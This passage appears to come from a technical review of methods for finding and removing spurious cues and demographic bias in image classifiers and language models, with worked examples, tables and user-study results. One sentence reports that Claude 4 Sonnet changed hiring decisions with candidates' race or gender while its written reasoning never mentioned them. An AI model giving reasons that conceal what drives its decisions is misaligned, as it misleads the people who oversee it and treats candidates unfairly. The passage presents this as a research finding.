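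When the researchers tested the cues themselves as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between biased and normal networks. TCAV still produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When a test image carried the cue, influence functions brought up more training images that also carried it. But the share of top-ranked images from the correct class, a common sign of a good ranking, also rose in the biased networks, which could reassure an auditor who had not noticed the tag. The researchers also automatically cut images into segments and treated each segment as a possible concept, but this isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

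They advise an auditor who suspects a visible cue to explain images that contain it, and to explain the score of the class that the cue predicts. In the hand task, the auditor would take an X-ray with a tag and explain the score for "pre-puberty". A TCAV user has to define the cue as a concept and test it against that class, and a user of influence functions has to start from an image that contains the cue. The advice is sound, but someone who knows the cue, has images of it and knows which class it predicts can also compute the insertion score, which directly measures the network's reliance on the cue.

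### A trial with 200 people

In the same study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or influential training images. Only one of the two groups received a hint about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

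| Participants saw | Normal model, no hint | Biased model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Biased model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants rejected the biased model only when they had a hint and saw TCAV scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanation methods is effective for people who don't already know the cue.

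The results can also be read less harshly. Without a hint, heatmaps and TCAV scores lowered the median for the biased model from 4 to 3 and left it at 4 for the normal one, so they made participants somewhat more cautious about the biased model. Influential training images lowered both medians to 3, which suggests that they made participants more cautious in general and didn't help them detect the bias. A median of 3 would still not have stopped anyone from using the biased model. Professional auditors might do better than this group, in which 52 people had no familiarity with machine learning.

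Even faithful explanations may not be enough for people to find a model's mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people had trouble spotting the mistakes of a linear model of house prices, even though they could see its coefficients.

### Two replies

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the similarity values are hard to interpret. A heatmap method they invented to output pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, where a perfect method scores 1. They also point out that heatmaps, concepts and training images each need a different measure of similarity, so scores can't be compared across the three.

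The second objection is correct. The first may not apply to the original figures, because Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity below 0.001 between two random images, whereas their known-cue values for the tag and the blur ranged from 0.13 to 0.88. The two teams probably computed or scaled the heatmaps differently.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a classifier. The images were simple computer-drawn shapes, and the cue was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart, using explanations from 70 networks of each. Its accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks is the explainer divergence score, and guessing gives 0.5.

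| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every score was better than guessing. For the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would have let a person classify them the same way.

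So explanations can contain information about a cue that is absent from the image. But the classifier was trained on 70 networks with exactly the cue it later had to detect. An auditor, who doesn't know the cue in advance, would have to guess it and train many networks with and without it to use the same method. The result therefore doesn't contradict the trial with 200 people, who had to rely on what they could see.

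The other reply, *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023), tests different methods. The researchers trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and added one of three cues (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction) to between 0 and 100% of the positive images. Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels that rank in the top 10% of the image's pixels by attribution. If a tag covers 200 pixels and 150 of them are in the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.75, while a random heatmap would average 0.1. They also checked whether the explanation changed when the cue appeared or disappeared.

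SHAP did best of the five post-hoc methods. It was very good at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines, probably because it scores whole patches of an image, and a patch can cover a small tag more easily than a long line. Attri-Net, a network designed to produce a map for each disease before making a prediction, had the most balanced results. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the cue about equally whether or not the network relied on it, which is consistent with the false alarms in the earlier study.

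Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking a finished network. Their evidence supports this for known, visible cues, and the 2022 study had not tested SHAP. But they knew which pixels to check, and they measured sensitivity only on images that contained the cue and whose diagnosis changed because of it. They did not ask anyone to look at the explanations, though they call a trial that does so the ultimate test.

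### When explanations make people trust an unfair model

People can often judge images without help, so it is hard to tell how much an explanation helped them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) raises this problem with earlier user studies and adds that most of them measured trust instead of understanding. People can rely less on intuition with tables of personal data, which several recent trials have used to study unfair decisions.

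In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people the output of a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, it is 93.7% accurate, slightly below the 94.8% it would get by predicting that everyone passes. Each participant judged eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's features and the real exam results of similar candidates. All the information was accurate, but none of it showed how the model worked.

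Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also followed the model in more of their wrong decisions about candidates (89.3% against 75.3%). Their average trust rating was 25.3, against 16.8 in the group that saw least. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other two, but nobody in any group worked out the rule completely.

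Correll and colleagues deliberately left out attributions, which would have shown that only race and gender mattered, so the trial is not evidence against attribution methods. It does show that a company could make a discriminatory model look fairer without publishing false numbers. A table of pass rates by race and gender would have immediately revealed the model's discrimination.

A larger trial did show participants what the model used. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues surveyed 818 people, mostly non-experts, about a model that recommends loans. On test data, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each participant saw explanations of seven decisions, including two for a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different results. Six groups saw displays from existing tools, including SHAP and LIME, and five saw modified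 displays.

The researchers report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In one experiment, they added explicit values to a display that had only shown how the output changes with each input. Comprehension rose by 0.68 and perception of bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26. If the answers followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen participant who saw the values would have a 68% chance of understanding more than one who did not, but only a 56% chance of perceiving more bias.

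In another experiment, researchers made the display more complicated without changing the model. Perceived bias fell by 0.27 and trust rose by 0.20, although comprehension hardly changed. When they replaced the model with a fairer one and kept the display the same, trust rose by 0.44. Participants also trusted the model much more if they expected it to give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them one (d = 1.26).

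These results are more favourable to explanations than those of Correll and colleagues, but Kaufman and colleagues had no group without an explanation. They also listed sex among only five inputs and asked directly about discriminating factors, which was a strong hint. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because it listed sex and age.

A persuasive explanation can also lead people to accept bad advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without experience of AI switched to the AI's answer in 73.3% of cases when the advice was wrong and came with a written explanation. They switched in 76.7% of cases when the advice was right, so the explanations barely helped them tell good advice from bad. People with experience of AI followed wrong advice in 36.9% of cases when the explanation was written and in 59.0% when it was a bar chart.

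### Showing people the bias itself

Software can display a bias directly, instead of explaining a decision and leaving people to notice the bias themselves. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, with 48 people in the United States who decided whether to grant prisoners parole. Each participant worked under three conditions: without AI, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias and the inputs responsible for it. The researchers simulated the recommendations and charts, and built the cases so that reoffending was equally common in every group.

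For each participant, the researchers measured the absolute difference in accuracy between Black and white prisoners, and between men and women. Both gaps shrank significantly, which the researchers attribute to the charts. But participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with a recommendation and 32 with the chart, and fewer decisions produce larger gaps by chance. The last column of the table below gives the gap to expect from someone who treats everyone alike and is right 60% of the time, which is about the accuracy in all three conditions.

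| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| Recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

The expected gaps fall about as much as the observed ones. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers had no significant effect, but this calculation suggests that they could account for the whole improvement in accuracy gaps. A trial with equal numbers of decisions would settle this. The idea is still reasonable, but developers must diagnose a model's bias before they can chart it accurately.

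### AI agents as auditors

Software agents can now do much of the inspecting. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built one from a language model that can also process images. Given an image model and a target, such as "teacher", the agent works as follows:

1. It looks at images with high scores and proposes attributes that the model might rely on.
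2. It generates or edits images to vary those attributes, and records the model's scores.
3. It states a conclusion, for instance that the model prefers teachers in classrooms.
4. A separate language model describes new images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. An image generator produces them, and the agent checks the scores.
5. If the two sets of scores are not far enough apart, the agent revises its conclusion and starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

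The researchers tested the agent on 130 models in which they had planted 18 kinds of reliance on particular visual features. One bird detector, for example, lowers its score unless the bird is on a beach. The agent consistently did better than agents that did not check their own conclusions. It also found faults that nobody had planted. CLIP's image network recognised teachers partly by the classroom, and a version of YOLOv8 trained for autonomous driving relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

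Like the automated search for biases in language models by Arcuschin and colleagues, the agent guesses which cues a model relies on and tests those guesses by experiment, so the user doesn't have to suspect anything beforehand. It uses no heatmaps or concept vectors. The planted faults were probably easier to find than natural ones, because each followed a single explicit rule. The agent can also test only attributes that an image generator can vary, which would be a problem for subtle differences between X-ray machines.

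In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a language model took the place of a human auditor and judged whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. It received between one and five of the most important features from a sparse autoencoder, and its judgments improved as it received more features. This shows that the features contained useful information, but not that a person would have used it equally well.

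Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, asked an agent to find biases they had planted in clinical language models. One model favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third gave Asian patients lower doses. The agent's success depended partly on how well each model had kept its general abilities and natural style during the training that planted the bias.

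Among 19 models from an earlier project, one tool for reading a model's activations worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Planting a bias can also make a model unable to explain itself. Some models that had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" gave no reasons when an auditor asked for them. A method may therefore fail on a planted bias because the training damaged the model, but it might still work on a bias that an undamaged model had picked up from its data.

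## Removing the biased component from a trained model

Once an experiment has confirmed that a model relies on a cue, its developers can try to remove the cue from the model's internal activations while leaving the rest unchanged. Vitry and colleagues removed suspicious concepts from bird classifiers this way. Such an edit takes far less computation than training a new model, and it is also a demanding test of the explanation behind it. If a concept vector or a sparse feature represents gender, removing it should end the gender bias without making the model worse at its task.

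### Projecting out a concept vector

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced projective class artifact compensation, or P-ClArC. It adds a step after one layer of the network. The step measures how far an activation a extends in the direction of the cue's concept vector v, and replaces that component with its average over clean examples, meaning examples without the cue:

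a′ = a − (v·a − v·z)·v

Here v has length 1 and z is the mean activation of the clean examples.

Take a = (5, 2), v = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (1, 0.5). The component of a along v is 0.6·5 + 0.8·2 = 4.6, and the clean average is 0.6·1 + 0.8·0.5 = 1.0. The step subtracts the difference, 3.6, times v, or (2.16, 2.88), which leaves (2.84, −0.88). The component along v is now 1.0, equal to the clean average.

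Suppose, however, that the first coordinate carries evidence of disease and the network uses it as the disease score. The edit has cut that score from 5 to 2.84. For a linear score, P-ClArC amounts to a change of weights, and here the score a1 becomes

0.64·a1 − 0.48·a2 + 0.6

The evidence in the first coordinate now counts for only 64% of what it did before. This also affects images that never contained the cue. For example, the score of an image with the activation (5, 0.5) drops from 5 to 3.56, so with a threshold of 4 the edit would reverse a correct diagnosis.

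Anders and colleagues and Delzer and Bender describe several conditions for a safe projection:

- The evidence for the task lies at right angles to v. Anders and colleagues call this a "strong assumption", and it is less likely to hold when the dataset is small or the network entangles its concepts.
- Clean examples all have about the same component along v, so the edit hardly changes them.
- The cue is not legitimate evidence for another class. The projection applies to every image, so removing water from a bird classifier would do harm if the same network also had to recognise lakes.
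- The vector comes from examples of a single class, with and without the cue. Otherwise it also picks up the difference between the classes.

The small X-ray network shows that a vector from a single class may not be enough. For patients with a lesion, the hospital tag moves the hidden activations from (1,0) to (3,1), a shift of (2,1). For healthy patients, it moves them from (0,0) to (2,0). Projecting out the direction (2,1), with (1,0) as the clean mean, gives these scores:

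| Image | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lesion nor tag | 0 | 0.4 |
| Lesion only | 1 | 1 |
| Tag only | 2 | 1.6 |
| Lesion and tag | 2 | 1 |

After the edit, the score of patients with a lesion no longer depends on the tag. But a healthy patient with a tag now has the highest score of all, so no threshold separates the sick from the healthy. The edit works only if the cue shifts the activations in the same direction in every class. Another layer may satisfy this condition better, though Delzer and Bender warn that finding the right layer can take extensive tuning.

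P-ClArC was designed for a cue that appears in only one class. In that case, the biased network already classifies clean examples correctly, so the developers can insert the projection without retraining. If the cue is distributed differently, they may have to retrain the layers after the projection. They must keep the earlier layers fixed, because otherwise the network could learn to encode the cue in a new direction that the projection does not remove.

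*SteerRM* (2026) describes a violation of the right-angle condition in reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training. These models gave higher scores to answers formatted with headings and bullet points. The average difference in activation between formatted and plain answers also contained information about the quality of the content, so subtracting it removed information needed for scoring. Suppressing individual sparse features separated format from quality better.

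Researchers should also confirm that a model uses a concept before removing it. *UNMASK* (2026) applied eight correction methods to a classifier of film reviews, targeting eight suspected features, none of which had a confirmed causal effect on the classifier's decisions. Seven methods changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point and brought little or no improvement on other collections of text. The eighth, LEACE, erases everything about a concept that a linear classifier could recover. It lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2% because it also erased information about sentiment, which the task required. These figures come from one network and one training run.

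### Deleting gender features from an occupation classifier

Marks and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features instead of a single concept vector. Their method, SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), doesn't require any examples labelled for the cue:

1. Find the sparse features with the largest effects on the classifier's decisions.
2. Have a person inspect each one, by reading the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more or less likely, and mark those that are irrelevant to the task.
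3. Set the marked features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still at zero.

They tested it on biographies from Bias in Bios. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Methods that balance the groups cannot work on such data, because it has no female professors or male nurses. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

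For a classifier built on a language model with 70 million parameters, the search found 67 features, and the researchers marked 55 as irrelevant. Deleting those 55 raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%, and retraining raised it to 89.0%. The researchers also used gender labels to choose the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Deleting these instead gave the same average accuracy but a worst-group accuracy of only 62.9%. Choosing features by human judgment therefore worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels, which an auditor might not have.

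The 2026 results of Yin and colleagues for Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, show what each step contributes. The table shows how often each classifier's output matched the person's occupation and how often it matched their gender, for which chance is 50%.

| Classifier | Matches occupation | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% |
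| Marked features deleted | 72.8% | 51.6% | 43.7% |
| Marked features deleted, classifier retrained | 94.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% |
| Simpler probe on the same features | 90.5% | 51.5% | 87.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 50.2% | 91.7% |

Deleting the features almost eliminated the dependence on gender, so the explanation had identified the right ones. But the classifier became only slightly better at recognising occupations. It had learned its weights while gender was available, and they were poorly suited to the remaining features. Retraining added 48.7 points to worst-group accuracy, more than the 39.6 from the deletion.

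Retraining alone would probably not have achieved this. The original classifier had learned from the same biographies and reached 4.1%, and without the deletion a new one would presumably learn to use gender again. The explanation identified features that the classifier should not use, and the classifier then learned to use better evidence largely through retraining. With both steps, it matched a classifier trained on balanced data, which developers of a real system may not have.

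The simpler probe skips the search for causal effects but still relies on explanation, because Yin and colleagues also set irrelevant features to zero for it. Comparing it with SHIFT therefore gives a rough idea of how much the search adds. SHIFT with retraining beat the probe by 19.0 points on the model with 70 million parameters and by 4.9 points on Gemma-2-2B, but scored slightly lower on the 9-billion-parameter version (90.3% against the probe's 91.0%). Knowing which features to exclude seems to matter more than how one finds them, at least in larger models. Deleting randomly chosen features before retraining would test this more directly.

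A person may not have to read the features either. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge them. Its judgments agreed moderately with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for occupation (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also selected features with a probe trained on gender labels, which requires no judge, and found it a good substitute where such labels exist.

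### Editing models that screen job candidates

Employers already use language models to screen résumés, and having a person check the recommendations is not a reliable safeguard. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated models that preferred certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

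Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate could remove most of the bias from its decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked in a more realistic setting. They changed the names on 111 information technology résumés to signal race and gender, then asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

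When researchers gave four open models a simple prompt, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from about 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The biases favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps remained about as large after the researchers deleted the careers page's diversity statements from the prompt.

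Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the measurable bias, but the bias returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the open models. For each layer, they took the difference between the average activations for prompts about White people and for otherwise similar prompts about Black people. They divided the difference in each unit by that unit's standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction u for race. They computed a direction for gender in the same way. At every token and in every layer, the edit changes the activation h to

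h′ = h − Σ (u·h − b)·u

where the sum runs over the two directions. This is the same operation as P-ClArC with a different target. Neither race is a "clean" reference, so b is the midpoint between the two groups' average components. If those averages are 3 and 1, the edit sets every activation's component to 2.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and to less than 2.5 points in all of them. It worked on real résumés even though the directions came from a separate set of artificial prompts. It also worked when the researchers replaced the names with a proxy, membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from two historically Black colleges over those from Georgetown and Emory, and the edit largely removed this preference, which deleting the names could not have done. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige or region,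 but the fact that an edit aimed at race and gender worked suggests that race was a large part of the effect.

To measure the cost, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The MMLU losses are small except for Gemma-3 12B, but MMLU doesn't measure how well a model chooses candidates. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points, which is reassuring, although a model could accept the same share of candidates and choose different people. An employer would want to know whether the edited model still prefers the better qualified of two applicants.

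Evidence that race and gender edits generalise is also mixed. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race from two smaller models. That attempt removed about half of the bias and transferred poorly to prompts with a different format.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of the bias had reversed between model generations. Models that favoured names associated with Black people also tended to favour women's names, and the only model that favoured White-sounding names also favoured men's. Giving one group a bonus would therefore make some models more biased. Setting the component to a midpoint avoids this problem because developers don't need to know which group the model favours.

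Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used the same résumés to study a different direction. They computed this expertise direction by subtracting a model's average activation for statements such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from its average for statements by experts. Adding the direction to Gemma-2-2B's activations raised the share of candidates it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%. In a separate task, models answered professional questions from users who mentioned their race or gender. These details changed how far the activations extended along the expertise direction but had little effect on the complexity of the answers. The groups with the highest values differed between models.

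A difference in activations may explain why a model can pass a simple swap test and then discriminate when the prompt contains a careers page, although the difference is not in itself an unfair decision. It is therefore reasonable to look inside a model even if its outputs seem fair, and to test an edited model with many kinds of prompt.

### Side effects of editing features

The value that replaces a removed component can affect whether the model still works. In preliminary tests, Karvonen and Marks set the race and gender components to zero instead of the midpoint. This worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral, but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suggest that these models' unusually large activations may be the cause. If the two groups' average components were 101 and 99, moving them to 100 would be a small change, but moving them to 0 would produce activations unlike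 any that the later layers had processed in training.

Removing a bias can also remove knowledge that the model needs. For instance, a model that translates a biography has to recognise gender to choose the right pronouns. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether they could reduce stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B without damaging its ability to associate names with a race or gender. They compared deleting sparse features chosen by their estimated effect on the output with deleting those chosen by their correlation with a demographic group. Deleting features with large estimated effects reduced stereotypes about the race and gender of people in various professions, and the model could still recognise the associations between names and demographic groups.

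These reductions can be modest. Shan and Mueller measure stereotyping as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and an even split between groups. In one case, deleting gender features lowered this measure by 6% and slightly improved the recognition of names. If a model had called 80% of the people in a profession men, a 6% reduction would lower that figure only to about 79%.

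Deleting the features with large effects worsened the bias in the level of education that the model associated with each profession. Shan and Mueller call the cause "prior collapse". Deleting features chosen by correlation worked better for education, so a method that succeeds for one attribute may fail for another.

Deleting a single feature can also either increase or decrease bias. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measured how individual features affect several types of bias and found both increases and decreases. Roughly 18 to 20% of the feature and bias-type pairs showed a medium or large effect. A label such as "female names" is therefore not enough to predict whether deleting the feature will make a model fairer.

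Deleting many features at once increases the risk of unwanted changes. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites experiments on making models forget dangerous topics, where deleting several sparse features caused side effects at least as large as those of existing methods. It also describes a "whac-a-mole dilemma", in which reducing one bias amplifies another.

A model edited to treat men and women alike could still reject disabled applicants more often, so developers should also measure attributes they did not edit. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders, and did not examine age or disability, which may behave differently. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) studied 29 models and 177 occupations. It found that alignment, the training that adapts a model to human preferences, shifted the internal representation of disability towards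 lower odds of being hired and shifted those of race and gender in the opposite direction.

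## Retraining the model, and how the corrections compare

Developers can also correct a model by retraining it instead of editing its activations. They have to change either what the training penalises or what the data contain, because the cue still predicts the label in the original data.

### Penalising attributions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a network to have small gradients for the parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. Their loss is

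−Σ_n Σ_k y_nk·log p_nk + λ1·Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd·∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ2·Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, where p_nk is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if someone has marked input d of example n as irrelevant, so training pushes the slope for that input towards zero. The third term keeps the weights θ small.

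The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade depended on which digit was shown in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% for one trained and tested on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the level without squares.

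The penalty has the same weakness as the gradient, however. In the small X-ray network, the gradient of the score at (1,1) is (0,0), so a penalty on the tag's slope would be zero for every image with both a lesion and a tag. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of the input:

penalty = max ‖m·∇f(x + m·ξ)‖ over all changes ξ smaller than ε

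The mask m restricts both the changes and the penalty to the irrelevant inputs. If ε is 0.6, the neighbourhood of (1,1) includes images in which the tag has faded below half strength. The tag's slope in those images is 2, so the penalty is 2. If ε is 0.3, the penalty is still zero.

Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so they tried three approximations. One takes the worst of several random changes, another searches for a bad change by following gradients, and the third computes an upper bound using intervals. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the digits and on two sets of real photographs.

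| Training | Digits with squares | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Robust, random changes | 88.9% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Robust, gradient search | 89.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Robust, interval bounds | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

All three versions did better than the original penalty, but the best one differed between datasets. The plant results for the original penalty and for random changes varied by more than 20 points between runs. Marking every image is laborious, but Ghitu and colleagues got good results with masks for only 20% of the training examples.

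Developers must also choose which score's attribution to penalise. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, penalise the relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation assigns to an image's background. They point out that penalising only the winning class's heatmap is not enough, because the background can also change the decision by lowering another class's score, as the hospital tag did in the earlier example with diseases A and B. The original ISNet computed a heatmap for every class, so its training time grew with the number of classes. One of the faster versions explains a single quantity, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of the lowest-scoring class. This quantity depends on all the scores, so one heatmap per image is enough.

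### Penalising sensitivity to a concept

A mask can't separate brightness or a colour cast from the object, because the cue covers the whole image. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, penalise sensitivity to a concept vector v instead. Their method, RR-ClArC, adds this term to the loss:

penalty = (∇_a[m·f(a)]·v)²

Here a stands for the activations of one layer, f for the class scores computed from them, and m for a list of numbers that selects the classes to correct. In the small X-ray network, the sensitivity to the tag was 1.5, so the penalty would be 2.25. As with P-ClArC, developers freeze the layers up to the chosen one.

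Limiting a correction to selected classes is useful when a spurious cue for one class is legitimate evidence for another. Dreyer and colleagues corrected a network that used a printed timestamp to recognise tench, a kind of fish. Penalising the timestamp only for "tench" preserved accuracy on classes such as "digital clock". P-ClArC, which projects the cue out of every image, reduced accuracy on those classes.

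A-ClArC, an earlier method, adds the cue to every example during retraining. For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and images with the cue have an average component of 4.6 along it, a clean activation of (1, 0.5) has a component of only 1, so the method adds 3.6v to get (3.16, 3.38). The cue is then equally strong in all examples and can't help the model tell the classes apart, so the later layers have to learn from other evidence.

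Dreyer and colleagues compared these methods on three network designs and four datasets. The first two columns below show the averages of their 12 results, first on images without the cue and then on images with it. The last column covers only the hand X-rays, where the cue was brightness.

| Method | Without the cue | With the cue | With the brightness cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.9% | 53.7% | 46.8% |
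| Right for the Right Reasons | 80.3% | 60.8% | 49.1% |
| P-ClArC | 69.5% | 56.7% | 61.1% |
| A-ClArC | 79.2% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 72.4% | 74.1% |

RR-ClArC did best on images with the cue and lost little accuracy on the others. The input penalty hardly helped with brightness. P-ClArC's poor average is partly due to a few severe failures. On skin-lesion images without the cue, for example, it reduced one network's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7%.

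### Counterfactuals judged by a teacher

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) corrects a model by adding counterfactuals to its training data. The researchers began with a network that identified follicles at two stages of growth for toxicity tests on rats. Its heatmaps showed neither the expected reliance on layers of cells nor what the network relied on instead. The researchers then generated counterfactuals for a classifier trained on the same follicles. To turn an early follicle into a growing one, the generator made it larger instead of adding cells, which revealed that the classifier relied on size.

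Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses such images as follows:

1. For each training image, a generator makes a counterfactual that the model assigns to the other class.
2. A teacher, such as a medical expert, judges whether the new image really belongs to that class.
3. If it doesn't, the image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The model trains on the enlarged data, and the process can start again.

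Suppose a set of 800 X-rays contains 392 of sick patients with a hospital tag, 8 of sick patients without one, 8 of healthy patients with one and 392 of healthy patients without one, and the model relies on the tag. Counterfactuals of sick patients with a tag will tend to lose the tag and keep the lesion. The teacher labels them "diseased", so they join the 8 images of sick patients without a tag. Counterfactuals of healthy patients without a tag will gain one and join the other small group. If this works for every image in the two large groups, all four groups end up with about 400 images.

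The teacher needs to know what a diseased lung looks like but doesn't have to know about the tag. CFKD can work even when the small groups are empty, when none of the other methods compared below can be used.

### Corrections that use only group labels

Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the real evidence and that the last layer merely gives the cue too much weight. This assumption is false for the small X-ray network. An image with only a lesion has the hidden activations (1,0), midway between those of two healthy images, (0,0) and (2,0), so no choice of output weights can give the lesion image a higher score than both healthy ones. RR-ClArC would also fail here if it froze the hidden layer.

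Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, can adjust every layer. It is the method that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, and it minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

minimise over θ: max_g [ L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ]

L_g is the average loss on group g, n_g is the number of examples in it, and C is a constant that gives small groups extra weight. With C = 1, a group of 8 gets an extra 0.35 and a group of 392 gets 0.05. In practice, training updates the model on all groups at once and gradually increases the weight of those with high losses. It also needs strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) to stop the network from memorising its few minority examples.

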